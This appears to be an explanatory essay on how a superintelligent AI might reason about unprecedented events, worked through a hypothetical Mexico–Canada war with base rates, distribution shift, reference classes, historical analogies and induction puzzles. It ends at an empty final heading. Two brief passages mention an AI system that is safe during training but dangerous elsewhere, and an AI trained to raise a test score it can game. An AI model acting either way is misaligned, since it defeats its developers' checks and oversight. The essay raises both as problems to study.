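# How a superintelligent AI could reason about events with no precedent

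## The question and the Mexico–Canada example

Today's widely used AI systems learn from records of the past, chiefly text that people have written. Some events have no precedent in those records, meaning no earlier case similar enough, in the respects that matter, to guide judgement about them. A war between Mexico and Canada would be such an event, because the two countries have never fought each other. The example is a thought experiment and is useful even if such a war is unlikely. It raises the question of what a superintelligent AI, one that outperforms every human at almost every mental task, would need in order to think well about an event with no precedent, and whether learning from past data could supply it.

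The most important fact about the example is that the United States lies between Mexico and Canada, according to OpenFactbook's *United States*. About 1,800 kilometres of American territory separate the two countries at the narrowest point. By the CIA's figures, Canada has a land border of 8,891 kilometres with the United States and one of 1.3 kilometres with Greenland. Mexico borders the United States, Guatemala and Belize. For either country to invade the other, its army would have to cross the United States with American permission, fight its way across, or go round by sea or air.

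Neither country has nuclear weapons. War Data Lab lists Canada as a non-nuclear state, and Mexico has no nuclear arsenal according to *Military Strength*, a comparison of Mexican and American forces. Mexico has about five times as many full-time troops as Canada. According to the Government of Canada's *State of the Canadian Armed Forces*, Canada had 66,361 full-time troops in its Regular Force and 31,404 people in its Primary Reserve at the end of January 2026. By April the Regular Force had grown to 67,827, according to a government release that the member of parliament Chris Malette (2026) posted. *Military Strength* puts Mexico's active troops at 341,000. Other counts range from 287,000 to 387,000, probably because they treat the National Guard, a militarised police force, differently.

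Troop numbers don't show whether either side could reach the other. La Opinión's *Las carencias del Ejército mexicano y cómo impacta en la lucha* (2026), a report on the Mexican army's shortages, describes an air force that bought 12 supersonic fighters in 1982, still has nine and can fly three. Mexico is also one of the few countries whose army has no heavy tanks. Its forces are also needed at home. In February 2026, after a special unit killed the drug trafficker known as El Mencho, they could not contain a criminal response of roadblocks, arson and shootings across 20 states. Raúl Benítez-Manaut, a political scientist who studies security, told La Opinión that Mexico never had a reason to build conventional striking power, because the United States is too big and Guatemala too small to count as a real external threat. His comparison does not include Canada. Benítez-Manaut also estimates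 that 90% of Mexico's arsenal came from the United States, which once vetoed a Mexican purchase of 24 Israeli fighters, citing their American engines. The United States would therefore have influence over such a war well before anyone tried to cross its territory.

Nothing in relations between the two countries suggests that they will fight. They were on the same side in the Second World War and opened formal diplomatic relations in 1944. Canada had held back until then because Mexico expropriated foreign oil companies in 1938. Their disputes since have been minor, such as Canada's decision in 2024 to require visas again for most Mexican visitors. They have shared a free trade agreement with the United States since 1994, they traded goods worth $28.7 billion in 2023, and the three countries co-hosted the football World Cup in 2026.

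### Three tasks inside one question

The question "What about a war between Mexico and Canada?" combines at least three tasks, and a person or an AI could do well at one and badly at the others.

One task is to estimate the probability of the war, which means something only once the forecaster has fixed a period and a definition. The forecaster could, for instance, estimate the chance that the two countries' forces fight each other before the end of 2036 with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, a threshold many researchers use when they count wars. Such an estimate is very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster says one in a hundred, another says one in a million, and no war comes. A common scoring method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 for no war, 1 for war), so lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.0001 and the second almost exactly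 zero. Both scores are excellent, although the first forecaster thought the war ten thousand times more likely than the second did, so evidence about which forecaster to trust has to come from other questions.

Another task is to say how the war would go if it began. This is a conditional question, and the condition does more work than it seems to. A world in which Mexico and Canada are at war is a world in which something large has already changed, and whatever changed may matter more than today's troop counts. Write W for the war, O for some outcome, and R₁, R₂ and so on for the different routes by which the war might have come about. Then

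P(O | W) = P(R₁ | W) × P(O | R₁, W) + P(R₂ | W) × P(O | R₂, W) + …

where the bar means "given". Take O to be "the fighting stops within a month", and suppose, with invented numbers, that only two routes exist. On the first, the United States is intact and backs one side, and the chance of a short war is 90%. On the second, the United States has broken down and cannot control its own territory, and the chance is 20%. If the second route accounts for 80% of the ways the war could happen, the chance of a short war is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 34%. If the first accounts for 80%, it is 76%. An analyst who went straight to comparing tanks and aircraft would have skipped the step on which the answer mostly depends. And if the war never comes, nobody will ever find out who had the better account of it.

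The remaining task is to decide what someone should do. That depends on who is deciding, what they can do and what they stand to lose. A Canadian defence planner, an insurer and a Mexican exporter might accept the same probability and rightly act differently. A decision can also be made without full answers to the other two tasks. Suppose a contingency plan costs $1 million a year and would save $10 billion if the war broke out. Its expected savings exceed its cost if the yearly chance of war is above one in 10,000, so the planner only needs to know whether the chance is above that threshold. But if the estimate is little better than a guess, comparing cost with expected savings may be the wrong way to decide.

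### How a language model learns

The AI systems that people now ask such questions are mostly language models. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its developers collect a very large body of writing and split it into tokens. The program is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

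In training, the network takes in a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and computes a penalty. If the network gave the right token a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which comes to about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The procedure then works out which way each parameter would have to move to make the penalty smaller, shifts all of them slightly in that direction, and goes on to more text. Over n tokens, it is driving down the average

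L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where each p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually stood in that place, given the tokens before it.

This formula does not refer to facts, but a network cannot keep the penalty low on encyclopedias, newspapers and histories without learning a great deal of what those texts are about. Having the fact in some form helps it predict the word after "the capital of Canada is". Some grasp of how supply lines, alliances and exhaustion shape a campaign helps it predict the next paragraph of a military history. The network learns regularities that are spread across its parameters, along with some passages that it can reproduce word for word. It does not store a list of past wars to search when a new one comes up.

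After this first training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies, and tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. On the checkable tasks, the model makes many attempts, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Here the model learns partly from its own trial and error, which nobody had written down beforehand. When people use the finished model, its parameters usually stay fixed, but its output also depends on the text they supply. A user can give it this morning's news or the troop figures above, so it can work with facts newer than anything in its training. How it interprets those facts still depends on the parameters it learned in training.

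### Inside and outside the training distribution

The training distribution consists of the kinds of cases a system learned from and their relative frequency. Frequency matters because the penalty is an average over all the text. English-language writing contains far more about the Second World War than about the Chaco War, which Bolivia and Paraguay fought in the 1930s, so the Second World War has had far more influence on a model's parameters.

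Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, uses a translation program to explain the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution problems. The program learns to translate English into French from a large collection of translated United Nations documents. If its users give it other UN documents, the sentences are new to it, but they come from the same process as the training examples. Machine learning researchers call this an in-distribution problem. If the users instead type in their own sentences, with more colloquial phrasing, different lengths or different word frequencies, the problem is out of distribution. In both cases, the measure of success is the gap between the program's performance on the training examples and its performance on the new ones.

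By this definition any statistical difference is enough, so out-of-distribution problems are very common. Arjovsky gives the example of a self-driving car that learned in certain cities and has to drive in others. When people apply the term to one event instead of a stream of data, they usually mean that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce such an event. The Mexico–Canada war fits this stronger sense. News reports and histories contain a huge amount about Mexico, Canada and war, but no true account of a war between the two countries. Events can also be new in other ways, some of which are much harder for a learner to handle than an unfamiliar pairing of familiar countries.

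The words "almost every" are the most important part of the definition of superintelligence. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, since chess is all it can do. Most AI systems were similarly narrow when Arjovsky was writing in 2019. They could do the one or few tasks they had trained for, but generally no others. A single language model can now translate, write software, prove theorems and discuss foreign policy, though no AI yet meets the full definition, and some writers use a stricter one.

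The definition also measures a system only against people, and sets no condition on how it works internally or what it learned from. So if people are poor at judging events without precedent, like the one in the Mexico–Canada example, an AI could outperform all of them and still judge such events poorly.

### The argument in four steps

Many people have the intuition that an AI trained on the past must fail when the future stops resembling it, and that a superintelligence would therefore need some further ingredient. Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

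1. Learning systems judge new cases by what they learned from old ones.
2. Some situations have no old cases.
3. A superintelligence would have to handle those situations.
4. So it needs something that learning from past data does not give.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps only if lessons from old cases do not apply to unprecedented situations, a premise that people who make the argument tend to leave out. A version of that premise has real support. Arjovsky holds that out-of-distribution generalisation is impossible without assumptions about the task, and that the attempt is futile if the new data have nothing to do with the old. But Arjovsky spends most of the thesis looking for assumptions that do let old data help, ones that are roughly true of real problems and strong enough to improve a system's performance. The "something" in step 4 might then be as modest as a well-chosen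 assumption. Some people who find the argument convincing instead have in mind a faculty that no amount of training could produce. The wording of step 4 covers both of these very different conclusions.

The three steps before it are also open to doubt. A system may not judge only by old cases, as step 1 claims, because it can also learn from its own trial and error and reason from facts it meets only at the moment of use. Step 2 depends on how specifically a situation is described, since there are no old cases of war between Mexico and Canada but many of war between two states. Step 3 assumes that a superintelligence would have to deal with such situations itself, when it might do better to hand some of them to people or avoid them.

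## What makes a situation unprecedented

Almost any event has some precedents if it is described broadly enough, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of novelty. Each poses a different kind of problem for a learner.

The mildest form of novelty is a new instance of a familiar kind of event. The next exchange of fire between Indian and Pakistani troops in Kashmir will have its own date, place and casualties, but a forecaster can draw on decades of earlier clashes. A new combination of familiar parts is a little harder to forecast. The Tokyo Olympics moved from 2020 to 2021 and took place almost without spectators because of Covid-19. Olympic Games, epidemics and empty stadiums had all occurred before, but nobody had run the Games in those conditions.

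A familiar situation whose workings have changed is harder still. Before 1945, a government that let a territorial crisis with another great power turn into a war risked losing, but once both sides had nuclear weapons, it risked destruction even if its armies won. The grievances, troop movements and diplomatic notes could look much as they had in 1914 and still lead to a different outcome.

The hardest case is a possibility that nobody has conceived. A war planner in 1900 could not have assigned even a low probability to an atomic bomb destroying a city, because physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938 and the planner had no concept of such a weapon. Economists and philosophers call this unawareness. People who are unaware of an event divide the full 100% probability among the outcomes they have thought of and must decide from an incomplete list, whereas people who think the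 event impossible have considered it and given it a probability of zero.

### When the cases change and when the workings change

Machine learning researchers have their own terms for some of these differences. Write X for what a learner observes about a case and Y for the outcome it tries to predict. For wars, X might hold two countries' army sizes, alliances and distance from each other, and Y might be whether they fight within the year. The process that produces the cases then has two parts:

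P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in how often each kind of case turns up (P(X)), while how often each outcome follows in a case of that kind (P(Y | X)) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian hasn't changed. People who type colloquial English into Arjovsky's translation program also cause a covariate shift, because each English sentence still has the same French translation.

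In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates this with a program that controls traffic lights and observes the number of vehicles in each lane. If the flow of traffic has changed, the same count at the same junction can lead to very different queues a few minutes later. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates this kind of change as perhaps the hardest to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what the learner is trying to estimate. Training on more data from before the change only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong estimate.

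Researchers also use the term label shift, which means that outcomes become more or less common while the cases behind each outcome look the same as before. Wars might become rarer, for example, while those that break out still resemble past wars. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the arrival of a new category as an example of label shift. Used this way, label shift comes closer to unawareness than the other terms do, because a program that learned to sort cases into two categories cannot assign a case to a third.

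Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which variables the learner records. If X includes only troops and territory, nuclear weapons changed P(Y | X) in 1945. If X also includes nuclear weapons, P(Y | X) need not have changed, and cases with a new value for that variable simply began to appear in 1945. An apparent change in the rules is therefore often a sign that the learner is missing a variable.

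A single surprising outcome does not show that the rules have changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) assigns each X a probability distribution over outcomes instead of one fixed outcome, which leaves room for noise and hidden causes. Two countries with a 1% chance of war will occasionally fight. It takes many cases to distinguish a changed rule from chance, and a new kind of event usually provides only one.

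The vocabulary is not settled. In *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) complained that researchers did not agree on what counts as out-of-distribution learning, for example whether a learner must handle any new task or only a specified one. Their own definition does not require any relation between the old data and the new case.

A war between Mexico and Canada would be a new combination of familiar parts. Navies, trade embargoes, long supply lines and American mediation all have long histories. Technically, the war would be an extreme covariate shift, because the records contain no cases like it but the ordinary workings of war may still hold. If it came about through a breakdown of the United States, however, alliances, trade and deterrence in North America would no longer work as they do now, which would be a concept shift. The war might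 also start in a way that no analyst has listed. An analyst can therefore rely more on the history of supplying armies by sea than on the past behavior of the US government.

### Inside and outside the data

One way to measure novelty is to treat every case as a point in space, with one dimension for each recorded feature, and check whether the new point lies among the old ones. The usual boundary is the convex hull. If each past case were a nail in a flat board, the hull would be the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the nails. Predicting inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. Many people believe that learning systems are good at interpolation and bad at extrapolation.

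*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that the convex hull of past data is a poor test of novelty when the data have many features. It uses a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N old points unless N is greater than about 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 50 points for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100.

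Suppose a historian records 100 unrelated features of each of 95 past wars, and the next war comes from the same process. The chance that it sets a record high or low on any given feature is 2 in 96. The chance that it sets at least one record among the 100 features is 1 − (94/96)^100, or about 88%, and one record is enough to put it outside the hull of the past wars. The chance of falling outside the hull is higher still, because an unusual combination of ordinary values can also put a war there. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already explained the effect by noting that in high dimensions nearly all of the space lies close to the surface. For example, the outermost 5% of the radius holds just under 10% of the area of a disc, but more than 99% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball.

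Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun also tested real images, including ImageNet, a standard collection with about a million training pictures. They described each picture by features from inside a trained neural network. When they used 10 of the network's 512 features, 90% of the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures, but only 1% did when they used 30. Since image classifiers can do very well on test pictures like these, lying outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a prediction will fail.

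*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) objected that the activity inside such a network, though recorded as hundreds of numbers, varies in far fewer independent ways. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed that activity to eight numbers or fewer with almost no loss of accuracy, and in the compressed space most test images did lie inside the hull. But whether images lay inside the hull still did not explain which networks were accurate. Closeness to the training examples was a better guide, since a network was more likely to classify a new image correctly the closer it lay to one of them. These were small networks sorting handwritten digits and small photographs, so the result may not carry over to large language models. The two papers disagree about whether neural networks interpolate, but neither supports using the hull as a warning sign.

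Closeness to past cases is more promising, but it depends on which features one measures, and someone has to decide which of them matter. Mexico and Canada resemble two members of the European Union in their trade and shared treaties, but they also resemble Nepal and Bangladesh, which lie on either side of a much stronger country, India.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers have long known of the same difficulty in probability. In 1866 the logician John Venn pointed out that any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that an event may be common in one and rare in another. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If two such classes conflict, the remedy is to collect data on cases that belong to both. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that the problem also affects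 the main alternatives to counting frequencies, including accounts that treat a probability as a reasonable degree of belief.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a philosophers' story about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people in the crowd, only 10 paid for admission. The crowd includes 10 former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if one treats him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian. There are no statistics for Canadian former scouts.

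These numbers happen to settle whether Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers if nobody were in both groups, but only 10 people paid. At least one payer was therefore both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If 20 people had paid, the numbers would not have settled the question. The slip still shows that a reasoner who combines everything known can sometimes reach an answer that no single class gives.

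### A base rate for Mexico and Canada

The narrowest class for the Mexico–Canada war is the pair itself. Canada became a self-governing federation in 1867 and has not fought Mexico in the 159 years since. Zero wars in 159 years would suggest a probability of zero, which is too confident. The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, avoids this. It assumes that every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 100%, was equally likely before the evidence came in. If an event has then happened in s years out of n, its chance next year is

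(s + 1)/(n + 2)

which here is 1/161, or about 0.6%. Over the ten years to the end of 2036 the same reasoning gives 10/170, or almost 6%.

Statisticians also use a "rule of three" to set an upper bound on the yearly chance of war. If that chance were p, the chance of 159 peaceful years in a row would be (1 − p)^159. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/159, or 1.9%, so a higher p would make such a long peace surprising.

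Both results depend on when the count begins. Britain at first controlled Canada's foreign policy, and Canada gained legal independence in that field only in 1931, with the Statute of Westminster. Counting from 1931 leaves 95 years, so Laplace's rule gives 1/97, about 1.0%, and the upper bound rises to 3/95, about 3.2%. The later start date alone raises the estimate by two thirds.

Laplace's figures are also far too high. The United Nations has 193 members, which make 18,528 pairs. If each pair had a 1 in 161 chance of going to war in a given year, about 115 pairs would do so every year, far more than actually do. The figures are too high because the method starts by assuming that a yearly chance between 50% and 51% is as likely as one between 0% and 1%. That assumption is absurd for most pairs of countries, and 159 years of peace are too few to correct it.

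A wider class has more data. Political scientists often use Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816*, which lists 95 wars between recognised states from 1816 to 2007. For the same period, *Democracy and Peace*, a blog post based on these data, gives 784,441 pair-years (one pair of countries in one year) for which both countries have a democracy score. Dividing 95 by 784,441 gives 0.012%, or about one war per 8,300 pair-years.

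That calculation counts the Second World War once, although many pairs of countries fought in it. *Correlates of War Inter-State War Data (v. 4.0)* has two rows for each year that a pair of countries was at war, one for each country. Its 1,932 rows therefore represent 966 pair-years of war, or 0.12% of all pair-years. This figure is ten times the earlier one, partly because a six-year war counts six times. The chance that a given pair of countries starts fighting in a given year lies between the two.

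Narrower classes lower the estimate. Only about 2% of today's pairs of countries share a land border. Suppose 97% of the pair-years since 1816 involve countries that don't. Even if all 95 wars had been between such countries, the rate would be 0.0125%, and if half were, it would be about 0.006%. Full-scale wars between democracies are so rare that many researchers count none or almost none. If a tenth of the pair-years were between two democracies and none of them saw a war, Laplace's rule would give 0.0013%, with an upper bound of 0.0038%. With this many cases, the rule's starting assumption introduces little error.

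| Reference class | Wars and cases | Yearly chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Canada since 1867 | 0 in 159 years | 0.6% (upper bound 1.9%) |
| Mexico and Canada since 1931 | 0 in 95 years | 1.0% (upper bound 3.2%) |
| All pairs, counting every year of war | 966 in 784,441 pair-years | 0.12% |
| All pairs, counting each war once | 95 in 784,441 pair-years | 0.012% |
| Pairs without a common border (assuming 97% of pair-years and half of the wars) | 47.5 in about 761,000 pair-years | 0.006% |
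| Pairs of democracies (assuming 10% of pair-years and no wars) | 0 in about 78,000 pair-years | 0.0013% (upper bound 0.0038%) |

Excluding the upper bounds, the highest estimate is about 800 times the lowest. This matters because the defence planner's contingency plan is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of war is above 0.01%. The first four rows of the table favour the plan and the last two count against it.

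### What could justify choosing one class

Errors in the data matter less than the choice of class. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) found that more than 30% of the 95 wars needed a correction to at least one key entry, such as who took part, who started it or whether it was a war. Even if 30 of the 95 were not wars, the rate for all pairs would fall only from 0.012% to 0.008%.

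One good reason to prefer a class is that its defining feature helps cause the outcome. In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 on seven features that might make war more likely. When Bremer considered them together, a common border mattered most and a lack of democracy came fourth. The importance of borders makes sense, since neighbours have territory to quarrel over and can easily reach each other.

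The case for using democracy is weaker. *Democracy and Peace* also finds that democracies fight less, but after 1945 the link between democracy and starting wars disappears once the analysis controls for lasting differences between countries and changes from year to year. This is one blogger's analysis against a large academic literature, but it shows how much the result depends on what else the model includes. Mexico also fits the class poorly, since one party held its presidency from 1929 to 2000.

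Even a causally relevant reference class can obscure an important way an event could happen. Canada has fought Germany twice, as well as China and North Korea, though it borders none of them. Each time, it was part of a coalition in a larger war. Distant countries rarely start wars with each other, but a wider conflict can draw them in on opposite sides. A conflict that did this to Mexico and Canada would almost certainly involve the United States.

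An analyst could look for a class that takes account of the United States, such as pairs of countries with a far stronger one between them. Nepal and Bangladesh would qualify, and they have not fought in the 55 years since Bangladesh became independent. But adding those years to the 159 for Mexico and Canada makes only 214, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% a year by the rule of three. This class is more relevant than "all pairs of countries" but has far less data. Roth and Tolbert describe the same trade-off in life insurance. A class of people identical to the customer would be empty, so the insurer has to include people who differ, and there are many ways to choose them.

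Another possible justification is predictive success. *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* (2000) describes accuracy on data that the model has not seen as the usual gold standard for judging one. A researcher can fit a model to some years and see how well it forecasts others. Roth and Tolbert show why this works much better for many predictions than for one. A model passes their test on a group S of cases if

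average prediction over S ≈ actual frequency of the event in S.

Suppose two models pass this test on every group that anyone has tried, yet often disagree. Their builders can collect the cases where the first model gives a much higher probability than the second. The models' average probabilities over this new group differ too much for both to match the actual frequency, so at least one model fails the test, and its builder can correct it. Repeating the process removes most of the disagreement.

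The record of past wars can show which of two models is more accurate only if their forecasts differ for enough pairs of countries. Suppose one model gives every pair a 0.006% chance of going to war each year and another gives 0.06%. Across 18,528 pairs, they predict about one and 11 new pairs at war each year, so a decade of history would tell them apart. If they differ only on 50 pairs that resemble Mexico and Canada, they predict 0.03 and 0.3 over a decade. Peace among those pairs is likely under both models, so a decade of it would do little to show which is right. An AI that forecast every possible war would therefore have good evidence about its general accuracy but very little about its forecast for Mexico and Canada.

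The past frequency also has to remain relevant. *The Hazard of War* argues that the growing number of countries makes it wrong to treat the chance of war per pair as constant. The effect could be large, since 85% of the pair-years in *Democracy and Peace* fall after 1945, in less than a third of the period. The rate for all pairs is therefore mostly an average over the postwar world, with its many small states that have no quarrel and no means of reaching each other. Using it for Mexico and Canada means treating them as a typical pair from that world. That may be reasonable, but it is a judgement about the two countries that can't be derived from the average.

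### Precedents for something that has never existed

People often turn to analogies when there are too few cases for a base rate, because an analogy needs only one. Superintelligence, for example, has never existed, so some people dismiss warnings about it as speculation. Others answer by listing precedents for each specific danger. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire with a few hundred Spaniards. The Praetorian Guard, which existed to protect Roman emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax in AD 193 and sold the throne to the highest bidder. Milk suppliers in China added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, to watered-down milk because buyers judged its protein content by testing for nitrogen.

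One objection is that someone with enough history to choose from can find a loose analogy for anything. An optimist could compile an equally long list of powerful things that people feared and kept under control, from electricity to civil aviation. A list of disasters also leaves out the cases where the same conditions did no harm. Nearly every government employs soldiers who could overthrow it, and in most countries and most years they don't. If 20 palace guards seized power, that is 80% of them if there were 25 such guards but 1% if there were 2,000, and we can't tell which from a list of the 20.

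The three precedents also differ in quality. Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the people defending the Aztec capital. The conquest is therefore weak evidence that a small, clever force can defeat a large society unaided, but better evidence that it can exploit divisions within one. The melamine case depends on conditions that can be stated exactly: someone rewards a high measurement, the measurement is only a stand-in for what they want, and raising it is easier than supplying the real thing. Developers who train an AI system to score highly on a test can create the same conditions. Such an analogy gives a reason to expect a particular failure and a way to look for it, but not a probability.

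In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard how to use history, gave advice on comparing a present situation with a past one. They told officials to write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume, and then to list how it resembles the past case and how it differs. One of their examples was the American response to swine flu in 1976. After a soldier died at an army base, officials thought of the 1918 influenza pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but no pandemic came.

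In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong argued that analogies shaped the American decision to send large ground forces to Vietnam in 1965, and did not merely help to justify it afterwards. President Johnson's advisers concluded from the Korean War that they faced aggression by one state against another, that American troops could stop it, and that they should escalate slowly, because China had entered that war when American forces came near its border. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had neither a stable government nor a clear front line. Ball lost the argument. The analogy had given the advisers a description of the problem, a forecast and a plan together, which made it hard to give up any one of them.

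A little-known fishing dispute between Canada and Spain may be a better guide to a conflict between Mexico and Canada than a famous war would be. In 1995 a Canadian patrol ship fired warning shots at a Spanish trawler in international waters off Newfoundland and seized it in a dispute over turbot catches. Spain sent naval vessels to protect its other boats, and negotiators reached a settlement the following month. Canada and Spain were trading partners with no common border, as Mexico and Canada are, but they were also military allies whose boats were competing for the same fish. The incident makes it a little easier to imagine how friendly governments could come to use force, although nobody was killed.

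A language model trained on a large share of published history can find such cases far faster than Johnson's advisers could. It can also find precedents for almost any conclusion its user favours, so asking only for similar cases may make a bad analogy more persuasive. It is more useful to ask for cases in which the same conditions held but the expected outcome did not follow.

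## Why past data alone cannot settle a new case

No matter how many past cases an analyst collects, they still need a reason to expect the new one to resemble them. The philosopher David Hume asked what that reason could be in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). We expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because bread has done so before. Logic can't justify this expectation, because there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks like the others but doesn't nourish us, or in the sun failing to rise tomorrow. We might point out that such expectations have usually come true, but that helps only if what worked in the past will go on working, which is what we were trying to justify. Hume still thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but he wanted to know where that authority came from.

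In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that we cannot predict a new case just by assuming that the future will resemble the past. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2037, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. An emerald first examined in 2037 will be green if it resembles the earlier ones in being green, but blue if it resembles them in being grue. Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition contains a date, since people who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes from this that, before any induction begins, we choose the respects in which we expect the future to resemble the past, and that induction cannot show that the choice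 is correct.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) applies Goodman's puzzle to AI. Suppose developers train a system on examples of safe behaviour. Behaviour is "saferous" if it is safe in the conditions that held throughout training and dangerous in all others. Every training example is both safe and saferous, so the examples alone cannot determine which of the two the system will learn.

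### A proof by counting

Computer scientists call a mathematical form of this problem No Free Lunch. David Wolpert published the best-known No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s, but a simple version needs only counting. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, an unknown rule takes any whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. We know that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and we want to predict what it returns for 0.

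Such a rule is a table with 19 entries. We know three of them, and each of the other 16 could be any of 19 numbers, so 19^16 tables (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. If the answer for 0 is 7, 15 entries are still open, which leaves 19^15 tables. The count is the same for any other answer from 0 to 18. In general, with n inputs, k possible outputs and m known entries, k^(n−m) tables fit the data, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible output at any input we haven't seen. If all the tables that fit are equally likely, we have learned nothing about the answer for 0 from the three examples.

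Most people would guess 0, because the rule f₁(x) = x fits so neatly. Ebtekar and colleagues compare it with a rival:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The arithmetic wraps round after 18, as the hours on a clock do after 12. The product is zero when x is 4, 8 or 11, so f₂ also fits all three examples. When x is 0, the product is −352, which becomes 9 once we add 19 × 19 to bring it back into range. The two rules disagree on every input except the three known ones.

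Statistical theory gives a reason to choose a small family of rules, because a learner who picks from a large one can fit almost anything by luck. The rule f₂ belongs to the family a₃x³ + a₂x² + a₁x + a₀, which has 130,321 members, while there are only 361 straight lines, a₁x + a₀. But f₂ also belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members too, so the theory gives no reason to choose the straight lines over this family.

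The answer to a new case can depend entirely on which family of rules is assumed. Of the 130,321 rules with no power of x above x³, 19 fit the data, and they give 19 different answers at 0. Someone who assumes only that the rule belongs to this family therefore still knows nothing about the answer at 0. Someone who has seen the same three examples but also rules out x³ is left with f₁ alone and can be certain that the answer is 0.

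### Equal weight is also an assumption

Treating every possible history as equally likely is itself an assumption, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. They imagine someone who predicts each morning, for three days, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, judging only by the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. Wolpert concluded from results like this that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that averaging over equally likely histories assumes that learning is impossible, since it treats each morning as a fresh coin toss. They accept the weaker conclusion that any method that works from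 data alone must favour some possibilities over others.

Mexico and Canada have been at peace with each other for the 159 years since 1867. Only two possible histories match that record and extend it by one year, one ending in peace and the other in war. If we treat every possible history as equally likely, the chance of war next year is 50%. Laplace's rule instead treats every possible yearly chance of war as equally likely, which gives 0.6% from the same record. Both methods seem to assume nothing, but the first answer is about 80 times the second.

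### Learning from earlier problems

Experience can teach us which assumptions to make only if we already assume that successive problems have something in common. Without that assumption, the past success of straight lines is no reason to try them first on the next problem. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies here too. Suppose we have solved many earlier problems and know all 19 entries of each table. We can number the 19^19 possible tables. The series of problems is then itself a table, which lists the number of the right answer to each problem. The entry for the next problem is still unknown, and each of the 19^19 possibilities fits the earlier entries equally well.

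The argument also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a huge population of creatures, each born with one of the possible tables. The creatures receive a number each day, and only those that return the same number survive. After 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has those three entries right. But if the first generation contained all the tables in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 will get the fourth day's new number right, which is no better than chance. Real evolution had a better start, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

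An inductive bias is a set of assumptions that favours some generalisations over others. It can exclude some rules altogether, as when a learner considers only straight lines, or it can give them less weight. A language model can learn from its training text which patterns tend to carry over to new subjects, but only because its network and training procedure already favoured some patterns before it saw any text.

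Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take a set of candidate rules as input, alongside the data. Someone chooses these rules for the problem at hand, and the theory shows that the method does well compared with the best of them. If none of the rules takes account of American policy, even the best may forecast a war between Mexico and Canada badly.

### A bet on every program

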